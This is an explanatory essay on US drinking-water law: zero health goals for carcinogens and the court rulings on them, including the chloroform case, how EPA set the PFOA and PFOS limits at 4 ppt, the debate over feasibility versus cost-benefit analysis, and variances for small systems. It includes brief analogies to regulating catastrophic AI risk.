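The trade associations argued that EPA had wrongly believed Congress required zero goals. Judge Mikva, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found that the agency had made its own expert judgment that known and probable carcinogens have no safe threshold. The court upheld the zero goals in 1987 on that basis, which meant that better science could undermine a zero goal. In 2000 the same court struck down the zero goal for chloroform, after EPA had accepted evidence of a threshold.

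The associations also wanted EPA to show a "significant risk" before regulating at all, as the Supreme Court had required for workplace standards in a 1980 case about benzene. Mikva replied that the workplace law was worded differently. The Drinking Water Act, as it then stood, covered any contaminant that "may have any adverse effect" on health, and a chemical can have some effect without posing a significant risk. Congress had also by then ordered EPA to regulate all eight chemicals. Judge Williams, concurring, thought that order was enough to settle the matter. The "meaningful opportunity" finding that Congress added in 1996 works somewhat like a significance test, but it applies to which contaminants EPA regulates, not to the level of the goal.

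NRDC complained that EPA seemed to require proof that a chemical more likely than not causes cancer before treating it as a carcinogen. Mikva agreed that such a rule would probably conflict with the Act. If the evidence showed a 40% probability that a compound caused cancer, he wrote, a decision not to regulate it would be hard to defend. The 40% figure was only an illustration, and the court did not set a minimum probability. But the evidence on vinylidene chloride was much weaker than in his example. The court also accepted the extra factor of ten, since doubts too weak to justify a zero goal could still count towards the margin of safety.

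Companies challenged EPA again over its 1991 rule, which covered 33 more chemicals, this time arguing that new science had undermined the assumption. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Fabricare Institute v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), they relied mainly on a three-page letter to the journal *Science* from Bruce Ames and Lois Gold, plus a declaration by another scientist, Gio Batta Gori. Ames and Gold argued that low doses of carcinogens seemed less hazardous than most scientists thought. Neither document contained new experiments or a new analysis of existing data, and the judges held that EPA did not have to justify its policy again every time someone disagreed with it. But they stressed that the policy was recent and that the court had recently upheld it, so an agency relying on the same reasoning decades later might have to explain more.

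The companies had data on some individual chemicals. For example, studies of workers exposed to the pesticide DBCP had found no statistically significant rise in cancer. EPA answered that the studies lacked good exposure records and that the workers had mostly inhaled the chemical, and the court accepted this.

Studies of this kind could hardly have settled the question anyway. At a lifetime risk of 4 in 100,000, we would expect fewer than one extra cancer among 10,000 exposed people, so a study that finds no increase in cancer is weak evidence that the dose is safe, even if it is. Critics can fairly complain that this makes the assumption very hard to refute by counting cancers. They have a better chance of refuting it by showing how a chemical causes cancer and why that process can't start at low doses.

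In *City of Waukesha v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), the D.C. Circuit extended this deference to radioactive substances, for which EPA had proposed goals of zero in 1991. The challengers included Waukesha, which faced high costs for removing radium, and trade associations for the nuclear and mining industries. For radium, they relied on evidence from early twentieth-century factory workers who painted watch dials with luminous radium paint and swallowed some of it when they shaped the brushes with their lips. The workers' bone cancers suggested that risk rises with the square of the dose, so that a tenth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk.

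EPA preferred data on atomic bomb survivors, a much larger group whose doses varied widely and were reasonably well established. Nobody knew how much radium the painters had swallowed. Too few of them had received low doses to reveal a small risk, which could give "the illusion of a threshold". EPA also had evidence that a single track of radiation through a cell nucleus can damage DNA in ways that may lead to cancer. The court found the straight-line model reasonable and upheld the radium limits.

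EPA also set a goal of zero for uranium, although a federal health agency had found no evidence linking natural uranium to cancer in people. EPA classified uranium as a known human carcinogen because it emits ionising radiation, and other substances that do so cause cancer. The D.C. Circuit upheld the goal, distinguishing the chloroform case because EPA had not conceded that uranium has a safe dose. EPA was probably right about the physics, but the ruling allows it to set a goal of zero without direct evidence that the substance has caused cancer in anyone.

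### Weak and strong carcinogens

Multinational Business Services, a firm that commented on the 1991 rule, wanted EPA to replace zero with a level of negligible risk. It pointed out that "safe" doesn't mean free of all risk under other laws. The D.C. Circuit had held in 1987 that the Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" did not require EPA to prohibit every emission of a pollutant with no threshold. EPA answered in the Federal Register that the Clean Air Act has no separate tier of aspirational goals, so cost and feasibility may influence what counts as safe under that law. This is a good legal answer, and it probably explains why zero survived in the Safe Drinking Water Act but not in the Clean Air Act.

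The objection that zero treats weak and strong carcinogens alike still stands. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Water Pollution Standards Target Cancer Cases* reported that the limits on the eight volatile chemicals would avert an estimated 32 cancers a year, 29 of them from vinyl chloride. The four other chemicals with zero goals could therefore account for at most three. Some of that gap may reflect how much of each chemical people were drinking, but the goals don't show the gap because all five are zero.

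EPA conceded that a goal of zero provides no specific information about potency. It replied that it considers the cancer risk when it sets the enforceable limit, and aims for a lifetime risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Within that range, one carcinogen at its enforceable limit could pose a hundred times the risk of another, and EPA had said in 1987 that it might go outside the range if feasibility required.

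Cost had a more visible effect on the limits. Tightening four of them from 5 ppb to 1 ppb would have raised the number of community systems needing treatment from 1,300 to 3,800, and the capital cost from $280 million to $1.3 billion. EPA decided the extra reduction was not worth it. EPA based even the stricter limit for vinyl chloride, 2 ppb, on what treatment equipment could achieve at no expected extra cost. It mostly used potency to check limits it had reached by other means. If EPA printed the estimated risk at the limit beside each zero goal, the public could tell weak carcinogens from strong ones without any change to the goals.

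### The 2005 cancer guidelines

Under the guidelines announced in EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), the agency now begins with the available evidence, including how the substance causes cancer, and uses default assumptions only where that evidence is missing or inadequate. The guidelines also replaced the letter groups with descriptions such as "likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

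The straight line is still one of those defaults, but the revision made it easier to depart from. A company with good evidence of a threshold is more likely to get a goal above zero than it was in 1985. Where the evidence doesn't settle the question, EPA usually still sets the goal at zero, as it did for PFOA in 2024.

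## The chloroform ruling: when evidence rules out a zero goal

In March 2000 the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA's health goal of zero for chloroform. EPA had already accepted that small doses of chloroform probably don't cause cancer, but it had kept the goal at zero while it waited for more scientific advice. The court held that EPA couldn't do this, because since 1996 the Act has required it to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science" wherever its decisions rest on science.

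Chloroform is one of four trihalomethanes, by-products of chlorination that EPA has limited as a group since 1979. Suppliers can't simply stop disinfecting, because chlorine kills the microbes that spread waterborne disease. In 1998, more than 200 million Americans got water from systems that used a disinfectant.

### How a carcinogen can have a safe dose

The no-threshold assumption suits chemicals that damage DNA, but chloroform seems to cause cancer by killing cells. An enzyme converts it into reactive products, which at a high enough dose kill cells in the liver and kidneys. The surviving cells divide to replace the dead ones. This killing and regrowth continues if the exposure does, and every extra division is another chance for a genetic error to occur or for an old one to take effect. A dose too small to kill cells doesn't start this process, so it shouldn't add to the risk of cancer.

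The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of the Draft Chloroform Risk Assessment* (2000) describes an experiment in which mice that inhaled chloroform at 30 or 90 parts per million developed kidney tumours, while mice at lower concentrations did not. Other researchers later repeated the two higher exposures and found cell damage and regrowth in the kidneys. The review also reports that chloroform given to mice in corn oil by stomach tube caused liver cancer, but similar daily amounts in drinking water did not. A straight line that relates risk only to the daily dose can't explain that difference.

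### From zero to 300 ppb and back

EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform in July 1994. It relied on a study in which male rats that drank chloroform in their water developed kidney tumours, and it didn't yet know how the chemical caused them. Over the next four years, researchers published more than 30 toxicological studies of chloroform. In a project that EPA co-sponsored, a panel of ten scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain dose.

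On 31 March 1998, EPA published a notice that accepted the threshold and asked for comment on a goal of 300 ppb. In *Chloroform*, Schmidt called the chemical a test case for EPA, which was then updating its cancer guidelines.

On cancer alone, EPA calculated a goal of 600 ppb, which included a thousandfold margin below the dose that the animal studies implied was safe. But chloroform also injures the liver at lower doses, so EPA used a study of liver damage in dogs. It reasoned that a goal low enough to prevent the injury would also prevent any cancer that follows from it. With a reference dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a 70-kilogram adult and two litres of water a day, the calculation runs:

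0.01 × 70 ÷ 2 = 0.35 milligrams per litre

EPA assumed that people get 80% of their chloroform from drinking water:

0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28 milligrams per litre, which EPA rounded to 0.3, or 300 ppb

During 1998 it began to doubt the 80%. People also inhale chloroform, absorb it through the skin and may get some from food, and frequent swimmers may take in a lot of it. If EPA used its usual assumption of 20%, the goal would be much lower:

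0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 milligrams per litre, or 70 ppb

Both versions use the same toxicology. The goal falls by three-quarters only because EPA allots a smaller share of the safe dose to drinking water.

Some commenters opposed any goal above zero. They argued that there was too little evidence for a threshold, that chloroform might still damage DNA, and that people always drink it along with other by-products that do damage DNA. They also thought it illogical to set a goal of 300 ppb for chloroform when the proposed limit for all four trihalomethanes was 80 ppb. That last objection is weak because the limit applies to the four chemicals combined, and EPA's goal for two of the others was zero.

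In its final rule of December 1998, EPA rejected the scientific objections and called the case for a threshold "well founded", but still set the goal at zero. The agency called this an interim decision, to stand until it had consulted its Science Advisory Board and talked further with interested groups. Congress had required the rule by November 1998, and EPA saw no way to finish those discussions in time.

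The Chlorine Chemistry Council, which represents chlorine manufacturers, broadly supported the rest of the rule. But Water Online (1998) reported that the council believed EPA had ignored the weight of the evidence and 20 years of peer-reviewed research on chloroform. The council and the Chemical Manufacturers Association took EPA to court.

### Five defences of the zero goal

Before the judges ruled, EPA first asked the court to send the goal back for reconsideration, without offering to withdraw it in the meantime. The court refused. On 11 February 2000, the day of the oral argument, EPA released a draft of the Science Advisory Board's report, which supported the threshold approach. Two weeks later, EPA said it no longer wanted to defend the goal and asked the court to strike it down.

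The judges issued a full opinion anyway, because EPA had not promised to replace the zero goal with anything else. They also held that the companies could sue, since a zero goal would probably raise the companies' costs for cleaning up contaminated sites. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council and Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), Judge Williams rejected each of EPA's arguments.

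1. EPA said that a goal above zero would set a precedent and depart from its long-standing practice. Williams called it "a change in result, not in policy". The Act already told EPA to set the goal where it anticipated no harm, and EPA's proposed guidelines already told it to abandon the straight line when good evidence pointed the other way.

2. EPA said that it couldn't complete its discussions with the Science Advisory Board before the deadline. Williams accepted that consulting the board might be desirable, but new evidence can always contradict a finding later. The Act requires the best evidence available when EPA acts.

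3. EPA said that it was still unsure what share of people's chloroform came from drinking water. Its lawyer conceded, however, that a goal derived from the science would lie between 70 and 300 ppb. The uncertainty might have justified choosing 70 ppb, but it couldn't justify a number outside the range.

4. EPA said that the goal had no practical effect, because the enforceable limit would be the same either way. The court had already found a likely effect on cleanup costs. Even without one, Williams saw no reason why EPA could disregard its own findings.

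5. EPA said that its March 1998 notice was not its ultimate conclusion and that the zero goal was only interim. Williams dismissed these as "semantic somersaults". The duty to use the best available science covers any agency action, including a temporary one.

The second defence deserves more sympathy than it got, because it was reasonable to want outside scientists to check the first departure from a practice dating from 1985. But the court's answer to the third defence shows that EPA had a cautious alternative, which was to set the goal at 70 ppb in 1998 and revise it after the review.

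The court found the zero goal arbitrary and beyond EPA's legal authority. The companies had not challenged the no-threshold assumption itself, so EPA can still use it as a default. Under the Act, a zero goal is a scientific conclusion open to review, not a policy preference. Once EPA accepts good evidence of a safe dose, it may still set a cautious safety margin, but it can't return to zero for consistency or convenience.

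If legislators set a statutory goal of zero catastrophic AI risk, they would need to make clear that the goal is exempt from any duty to use the best available science.

### A new goal and the same limit

EPA's *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000) removed the zero goal on 30 May, without a public comment period, because the agency was only carrying out the court's order. Chloroform then had no health goal for almost six years. EPA proposed a new one in August 2003 and made it final in January 2006. The agency used the same reference dose, body weight and water intake as the calculation above, with the 20% share, to get 70 ppb.

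| Date | Health goal for chloroform | Limit for the four trihalomethanes combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 1994 (proposed) | Zero | 80 ppb |
| March 1998 (proposed) | 300 ppb | 80 ppb |
| December 1998 | Zero | 80 ppb |
| May 2000 | None | 80 ppb |
| January 2006 | 70 ppb | 80 ppb |

The limit replaced an older one of 100 ppb. It didn't depend on chloroform alone, because EPA uses the trihalomethanes as an indicator of the many by-products in chlorinated water and kept its zero goals for bromodichloromethane and bromoform.

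The 2006 rule raised EPA's goal for chloroform above zero, but it also made the limit on trihalomethanes, the group that includes chloroform, stricter in practice. Suppliers had previously averaged their results across the whole distribution system, so a system could comply while some customers received water up to 75% above the 80 ppb limit. The new rule required the yearly average at each sampling location to meet the limit.

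The 70 ppb figure is stricter than the World Health Organization's guideline value for chloroform, which is 300 ppb according to the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR).

### Discipline for EPA or an opening for industry

The case for the ruling rests mainly on EPA's own statements. The agency had considered the scientific objections to a threshold and disagreed with them, but then chose the zero goal that the objectors wanted. If EPA keeps a zero goal because of a deadline, or because interested groups need more time to talk, the goal is no longer a finding about health.

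New science can also lead to a stricter goal. In 2006 EPA lowered the goal for trichloroacetic acid, another by-product of chlorination, from 300 ppb to 20 ppb based on studies published since the 1998 rule.

Those who favour more precaution can point to studies of people. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* cites a pooled analysis of six studies with more than 8,000 subjects. Men whose water contained more than 1 ppb of trihalomethanes were 24% more likely to develop bladder cancer than men with less exposure. That would mean about seven extra cases per 1,000 men over a lifetime, hundreds of times the risk that regulators usually treat as negligible. The article concludes that a risk assessment based on animal studies of chloroform may greatly underestimate the danger to people.

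This is a serious argument about chlorinated water, but it provides little evidence about chloroform itself, because people always drink chloroform along with the other by-products. The EPA Science Advisory Board considered several of those by-products more plausible causes of some of the effects found in such studies. If the bladder cancer estimate is right, it supports a lower limit for the whole group rather than a goal of zero for chloroform, which would not have made anyone's water safer.

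The board's doubts about the threshold are harder to dismiss. It published its final report on 28 April 2000, four weeks after the ruling. Its members agreed that cell killing and regrowth were probably a cause of the tumours, and most preferred the threshold approach. But they warned that this might not be the only cause and that nobody had rigorously studied the alternatives. One recent experiment had found chromosome damage in the kidneys of rats after a high dose. According to the covering letter, "some" members thought DNA damage could contribute to kidney tumours at low doses, but according to the detailed findings, "most" did.

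EPA might have had a better case if it had relied on that doubt, since the Act doesn't require proof of harm. But EPA had rejected the argument about DNA damage in 1998, and the court held it to that position.

Later reviews have tended to support the threshold. *Research Recommendations for Selected IARC-Classified Agents*, which covers substances classified by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes the evidence that chloroform damages DNA as weak. *Chloroform* (Hartwig, 2025) reports that a German expert commission confirmed a workplace limit derived from the level at which liver and kidney cells start to multiply.

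The board also disliked having to classify every carcinogen as either having a threshold or not. It wanted EPA to estimate how much a weak effect on DNA might add to the risk at low doses, and complained that the zero-goal policy hindered this kind of modelling. The public could have learned more from such an estimate than from a goal of either zero or 70 ppb.

The ruling may also discourage candour, because an agency that wants to keep a zero goal has a reason to say as little as possible about thresholds. EPA lost the chloroform case because it had published its view of the science before it was ready to act on that view. In 2003 it kept its zero goal for uranium partly because it had never conceded that a safe dose existed.

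So far, the ruling has not made zero goals easy for industry to remove. For example, several commenters on the 1998 rule argued that dichloroacetic acid, another by-product, did not cause cancer by damaging DNA and so should not have a goal of zero. EPA replied that the absence of DNA damage was not enough, and that it needed convincing evidence of how the tumours did arise. Nobody had provided it, and the goal was still zero after the 2006 rule. Research into how a chemical causes tumours is expensive, and the companies that make or use the chemical have the strongest reason to pay for it. EPA is therefore more likely to receive evidence for raising a goal when a chemical has wealthy producers, whether or not that chemical is safer than others.

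## How the feasible limit is worked out

When a contaminant's health goal is zero, its enforceable limit depends almost entirely on what EPA considers feasible. In 2024, EPA set the limits for PFOA and PFOS at 4 ppt because that was the lowest concentration it thought enough American laboratories could measure reliably. It did not base the number on toxicology or on what treatment equipment could achieve.

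### Best, available and proven in the field

The U.S. Code defines "feasible" as feasible with the best technology, treatment techniques and other means that EPA finds to be available, "taking cost into consideration". Before making that finding, EPA must examine whether they work "under field conditions and not solely under laboratory conditions".

Until 1986 the Act referred to technology that was "generally available". EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) explains that Congress dropped "generally" so that limits would "reflect the full extent of current technology capability". EPA therefore thinks it can rely on a technology that few suppliers use, if someone has reliably shown that it works.

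The requirement for field testing also dates from 1986. It stops EPA from basing a limit on a process that has worked only in the laboratory, but EPA doesn't insist on full-scale trials with the contaminant being regulated. In its 1991 rule on lead and copper, EPA said a technology could qualify if it had worked at full scale on other contaminants and smaller trials supported a projection of how it would perform on lead and copper.

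A duty to use proven safeguards against catastrophic AI risk would depend heavily on this kind of projection. EPA can check its projections later by sampling the water, but developers can test a safeguard only against staged attacks and smaller failures, not against a real catastrophe.

EPA applies the definition through seven criteria. A technology should:

1. remove a high proportion of the contaminant;
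2. have a history of full-scale operation;
3. work in most parts of the country;
4. have a reasonable cost for large metropolitan systems;
5. last a reasonable time;
6. be compatible with a plant's other treatment; and
7. be able to bring all of a system's water into compliance.

Several candidate treatments for removing PFAS failed these tests. New methods of destroying the chemicals had no record of full-scale use in treating drinking water. Powdered carbon had some record, but its removal of trace amounts varied too much from plant to plant.

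In the Act, Congress declared that granular activated carbon is feasible for controlling synthetic organic chemicals, a large class that includes many solvents and pesticides and all PFAS. The carbon is a bed of porous grains that chemicals stick to as water flows through. EPA can't reject it for one of these chemicals as unproven or too expensive, and any other technology EPA names as the best available must work at least as well. The provision doesn't set a numerical limit, so EPA still has to find out how much of each chemical carbon can remove.

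Each rule with a numeric limit must list the technologies that EPA considers feasible, but EPA can't require suppliers to use any of them, so a supplier can use another treatment or switch to a cleaner source. For PFAS, EPA lists granular carbon, anion exchange resins and two kinds of high-pressure membrane, nanofiltration and reverse osmosis. It expects no supplier to choose the membranes, because they leave a concentrated liquid waste that is hard to dispose of. The list mainly shows that suppliers can meet the limit. Its one practical consequence is that a supplier that doesn't use the listed technologies and then misses the limit can't get one kind of variance.

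### Whose budget counts

EPA judges whether a technology is affordable by what "large metropolitan or regional public water systems" could reasonably afford. This standard comes from the House committee's 1974 report, since the definition doesn't specify who must be able to afford the technology.

This choice matters because treatment costs more per household in small systems. Suppose that removing a chemical costs $4 million a year in a city of 200,000 households and $50,000 a year in a village of 100. Each city household pays $20 a year, and each village household pays $500. If EPA set the national limit by what the village could afford, city households would lose protection they could have bought for $20 a year. Most Americans get their water from large systems, so a limit based on small systems' budgets would leave most people with less protection than they could afford.

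The large-system benchmark therefore makes limits stricter, as with the 3 ppb that EPA found feasible for arsenic. The Act provides for small systems separately, through lists of affordable technologies and through variances.

A court that gives little weight to committee reports might reject the benchmark, because it comes from one. But the rest of the Act supports EPA's reading. Congress told EPA to identify technologies that are affordable for systems serving 10,000 people or fewer, which would have been largely unnecessary if "feasible" already meant affordable for every system.

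### What laboratories can measure

The Act defines feasible in terms of treatment. A separate provision allows a numeric limit only where it is "economically and technologically feasible to ascertain the level" of the contaminant. The limit must also be a concentration that suppliers and regulators can check.

EPA expresses this constraint as the practical quantitation level, the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure within set margins of precision and accuracy during routine work. This level is higher than the detection limit, because a laboratory may be able to detect a chemical at a concentration too low to measure accurately.

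Leaving aside later adjustments for cost or other risks, the feasible limit is in effect the highest of three numbers:

- the health goal;
- the lowest concentration that affordable treatment can reach; and
- the practical quantitation level.

If treatment can reach the goal and laboratories can measure it, the limit equals the goal. For example, three other PFAS in the 2024 rule (PFHxS, PFNA and GenX) each have a goal and a limit of 10 ppt. If the goal is zero and treatment works well, the limit usually equals the practical quantitation level.

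In an older example, EPA says that in 1987 it set the limits for benzene and four other volatile chemicals at their practical quantitation levels, which is 5 ppb for benzene. Cost also counted against a limit of 1 ppb for some of these chemicals. Some commenters predicted that suppliers would struggle to meet limits set at the lowest levels laboratories could reliably measure. EPA says that suppliers have complied, and it later set limits the same way for dioxin, PCBs and several other chemicals.

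### How PFOA and PFOS came to 4 ppt

1. EPA set both health goals at zero, because it considers the two chemicals likely to cause cancer in people.

2. It then looked at treatment. Conventional water treatment doesn't remove PFAS, but the four listed technologies do. Commenters pointed to more than 45 military installations that had treated PFAS successfully for over 15 years. At a Chemours chemical plant in Fayetteville, carbon had reduced several PFAS to undetectable levels in water that contained as much as 345,000 ppt. EPA concluded that treatment could reach 4 ppt or less.

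3. It considered cost. Some commenters said that EPA had overlooked the expense of labour, construction and testing. EPA replied that it had counted these and found them reasonable for large metropolitan systems. It also checked whether suppliers might have to handle used carbon as hazardous waste, which would raise the rule's national cost by about 7%, and decided that this didn't change the result.

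4. That left measurement. EPA used the reporting levels from its national monitoring programme, which came from studies of several laboratories between 2017 and 2019. The calculation first finds, for each laboratory, the lowest true concentration at which a future result will fall between 50% and 150% of the true value, with 99% confidence. It then combines these figures into a level that at least 75% of laboratories should be able to meet, with 95% confidence. For both chemicals, the answer was 4 ppt.

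5. Finally, EPA compared 4 ppt with the alternatives.

| Candidate limit | Argument for it | EPA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Both chemicals are likely carcinogens | Not feasible |
| Between zero and 4 ppt | Some laboratories can measure lower concentrations | Nobody had shown that 75% of laboratories could do so reliably |
| 4 ppt | The closest measurable level to the goal | Adopted |
| 5 or 10 ppt | Suppliers need a buffer between the limit and the lowest reliable reading | A buffer is not a reason to set a looser limit |

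The measurement floor depends partly on policy choices. EPA could have raised it by demanding more precision, or lowered it by accepting a level that only half of laboratories could meet. Under the standard EPA chose, a laboratory that barely qualifies could report anything from 2 to 6 ppt for water that contains 4 ppt.

The floor may also have been out of date. Of the 53 laboratories that applied to take part in the latest round of national monitoring, 47 (89%) confirmed a reporting level of 2 ppt or lower with one of EPA's two methods. EPA treated this as evidence that results below 4 ppt were useful for screening, but not that they were precise enough for enforcement. The distinction is fair, because confirming a reporting level is not the same as doing the full calculation across laboratories. But a new study might well have produced a lower floor, and the Act requires a limit as close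 to zero as is feasible. EPA had a practical reason for caution, since a lower floor might have left too few laboratories to test the whole country's water.

Suppliers who wanted a buffer got one in the rules on compliance. A supplier breaches the limit only if its average over a year exceeds 4.0 ppt, and any result below 4 counts as zero. If its four quarterly results are 9, 5, 3 and 3 ppt, the true average is 5, but the calculation for compliance is:

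(9 + 5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 3.5 ppt

The supplier complies, so the limit is somewhat looser in practice than it looks. However, EPA chose to express the limit as 4.0 rather than 4. With only one digit, an average of 4.4 would have rounded down and passed.

Water utilities still dispute the result. In their lawsuit, they called the rule "neither feasible nor cost-effective", according to MG+M The Law Firm's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs* (2026). A limit can also be legally feasible years before most suppliers are ready to meet it. When EPA proposed the extension to 2031, it said that many systems need more time to arrange finance and to build and test equipment.

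### When treatment creates another risk

Treating water for one contaminant can make it worse in other ways. Under paragraph (b)(5) of the standard-setting section, EPA may depart from the feasible level if the technology used to determine that level would increase the health risk from drinking water, either by raising the concentration of other contaminants or by interfering with treatment that suppliers use to comply with other rules. The second could happen if a limit on a chlorination by-product were so strict that suppliers had to use too little chlorine to kill microbes.

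EPA must then choose the level that minimises the overall risk to health, balancing the risk from the contaminant against the risk from others that the treatment affects. It can't use this exception to set a limit stricter than is feasible. EPA doesn't weigh cost here, as it does under the cost-benefit override.

Several commenters on the PFAS rule warned that new granular carbon can release arsenic, temporarily pushing the water above the arsenic limit. EPA answered that suppliers can discard the first water through the carbon. One commenter estimated this at up to 350 times the volume of water the carbon bed holds. A bed normally treats about 84,000 such volumes before it needs replacing, so less than 0.5% is wasted. Suppliers can waste even less by buying prewashed carbon. EPA was right to keep the feasible limit, since a manageable side effect is a poor reason to leave PFAS in the water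 permanently.

### Is feasibility a sensible test?

Many American environmental and workplace safety laws use a similar standard, and legal scholars disagree about whether it makes sense. Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, defends what he calls the feasibility principle, under which regulators should reduce serious hazards as far as they can without causing widespread plant shutdowns. He stresses that an agency can take cost into account without weighing it against benefits. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, defines the standard similarly, as reducing a risk as far as possible without ending the activity that causes it.

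Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, argue that this approach leads to both too much regulation and too little, and that it has no moral justification. A regulator may impose huge costs for a tiny benefit because an industry can afford them, or reject a very valuable protection because some factories would close. In a Volokh Conspiracy blog post of the same title, Posner called the method "conceptually confused and economically incoherent". Masur and Posner propose cost-benefit analysis instead. Waisman (2016) quotes the economic rule they rely on, that a firm should take a precaution when the marginal benefits exceed the marginal costs.

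Driesen replied in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011) with an example in which preventing one painful death from cancer would cost an industry $10 million. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, each one costs $10 more, and hardly anyone is worse off. If the same $10 million closes factories and puts 10,000 people out of work, the cost is a serious harm in itself. Cost-benefit analysis usually treats the two cases alike because the totals are the same. Driesen thinks that who bears the cost should matter, and that small costs spread over many people shouldn't outweigh a death.

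His argument fits drinking water in a large city well, because the cost of removing PFOA is spread over every household's bill, while the cancers the chemical may cause fall on a few people. It fits a village much less well, because a few households bear the whole cost. His reasoning about concentrated harm therefore supports some relief for small systems.

Driesen's upper limit on regulation also does little to constrain drinking water rules. A water supplier whose costs go up doesn't normally shut down, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Driesen acknowledges that he designed his principle for factories, and suggests that for other activities one might ask how strict a rule could become before people widely gave up the activity. No city is likely to give up piped water. If laboratories could measure PFOA at a thousandth of today's level and carbon could remove it, the principle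 would support a limit that low as long as large cities could pay, even if almost nobody's health improved. At present, the limits of measurement happen to prevent this kind of overregulation.

Perchlorate is the best example for Masur and Posner's argument, since EPA considers all three possible limits feasible but none worth its cost. Driesen could answer that most water systems would pay very little, though that would not help the few that would need treatment.

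PFAS is a harder test for cost-benefit analysis. For the whole 2024 rule, which covers six chemicals, EPA estimated quantifiable benefits of $1,549.40 million a year and costs of $1,548.64 million, a surplus of $0.76 million, or about 0.05%. The cost total leaves out treatment for three of the chemicals, which EPA expected to add about 5%. Including it would make the costs exceed the benefits by more than $70 million a year. The benefits leave out the value of preventing damage to the immune and hormone systems, which EPA couldn't quantify. Whether the rule seems justified therefore depends mostly on how one values the omitted effects. The totals also don't show whether the last step, from 5 ppt to 4, was worth taking.

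Driesen found the same problem in one of Masur and Posner's own examples, a workplace limit on hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes cancer. For one possible limit, the government estimated costs of $552 million to $570 million and benefits of $53 million to $1.38 billion. The feasibility test was clearer, because any limit stricter than 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air would have threatened at least one industry's survival.

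In the same way, the feasibility test gave EPA a single limit for PFOA, 4 ppt, when cost-benefit analysis could not. This helps an agency that has to defend its limits in court. But it doesn't show that 4 ppt is the right limit, because a statistic about laboratories doesn't measure whether the protection is worth the cost. Feasibility works better as a starting point than as the whole test, and Congress has used it roughly that way since it added the cost-benefit override in 1996.

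Masur and Posner also object that what is feasible depends on what earlier rules have cost an industry. In drinking water, earlier rules can make a later one easier or harder to afford. A supplier that installs carbon filters to remove PFAS will also remove some pesticides and solvents, so a later limit on one of those may cost it very little. But the costs of separate rules also add up, and a supplier that could afford any one of them may not be able to afford them all.

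### Does the standard push technology forward?

If a limit can rely only on proven technology, suppliers may have no reason to develop anything better. Masur and Posner argue that a feasibility standard leaves regulators to choose between existing precautions and a ban, partly because courts expect so much evidence from an agency that relies on future technology. Driesen answers that cost-benefit analysis would make the problem worse, because the agency would have to estimate the cost of equipment not yet built.

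The arsenic rule suggests that a limit based on existing technology can still encourage new methods. In 2001 EPA listed activated alumina, an established treatment, among the best available technologies. It described granular ferric hydroxide, an iron-based material, as promising but didn't list it because nobody had demonstrated it at full scale. Iron-based materials then became the main way of removing arsenic, because water suppliers needed a cheaper way to comply and EPA couldn't require them to use the technologies on its list. These materials made the 10 ppb limit easier to meet but didn't lead to a lower one.

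Measurement has improved even faster. In national monitoring between 2012 and 2016, EPA's reporting levels were 40 ppt for PFOS and 20 ppt for PFOA. By the round that began in 2022, both were 4 ppt, and the number of participating laboratories had grown from 21 to 53. If EPA had used the same method with the earlier reporting levels, the rule's PFOS limit would have been ten times as high and its PFOA limit five times as high, but both goals would still have been zero.

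Such progress changes the limit only when EPA revises the rule. The limit reflects what was feasible when EPA wrote the rule, and a supplier that meets it has no legal duty to do better. Benzene's limit is still the 5 ppb that EPA chose in 1987, although laboratory methods have presumably improved much since then. EPA expects laboratories to keep getting better at measuring PFOA and PFOS. The lowest feasible limit will probably fall as they do, but suppliers will only have to meet 4.0 ppt until EPA revises the rule.

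## Small water systems: affordability, variances and exemptions

EPA decides what is feasible by looking at the budgets of large water systems, but the limit it sets also binds villages and mobile home parks. In 1996 Congress allowed states to grant a variance to a small system that can't afford to meet a limit, letting it use a cheaper treatment that removes less of the contaminant. As of January 2021, no state had been able to grant this kind of variance, because EPA had found all the relevant rules affordable.

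### Why treatment costs more in a village

If a treatment plant costs $100,000 a year regardless of how many customers it serves, each household pays $500 a year in a village of 200 households and $2 in a city of 50,000. Even a plant that cost twenty times as much would add only $40 a year to each city household's bill.

EPA's own estimates show the same pattern. Its 2006 Federal Register notice *Small Drinking Water Systems Variances* gives the average yearly cost per household in systems that had to install treatment under two recent rules.

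| People served | Arsenic rule | Disinfection by-products rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25–100 | $327 | $177 |
| 101–500 | $163 | $123 |
| 501–1,000 | $71 | $84 |
| 3,301–10,000 | $38 | $27 |
| 100,001–1 million | $21 | $7 |
| More than 1 million | $1 | $6 |

Part of the gap arises because a large system often draws on several sources and has to treat only some of them.

*Small Water Systems* (Humphreys, 2022) found that private owners ran about 70% of the community water systems serving 500 people or fewer, often as a sideline to a mobile home park or through a homeowners' association.

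### Variances and exemptions

For each limit, EPA must list treatments that are affordable for systems in three size classes: 25 to 500 people, 501 to 3,300, and 3,301 to 10,000. The list can include point-of-use devices, which filter the water at a single tap, except as a treatment for microbes. The supplier must own and maintain the devices or hire someone to do so.

If EPA finds no affordable treatment that meets the limit for one of these classes, it must look for a variance technology. This is the most effective treatment those systems can afford, and EPA may name it only if it still protects public health. A state can then grant small-system variances case by case, after giving the public notice and a chance for a hearing. The state must find that the system can't afford to comply through treatment, a different water source or a merger. For systems serving more than 3,300 people, EPA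 must also approve the variance.

Under federal regulations (eCFR), a system can't get a variance from a limit set before 1986. If EPA has since tightened that limit, a variance can't allow more of the contaminant than the old limit did. For arsenic, that ceiling would be 50 ppb.

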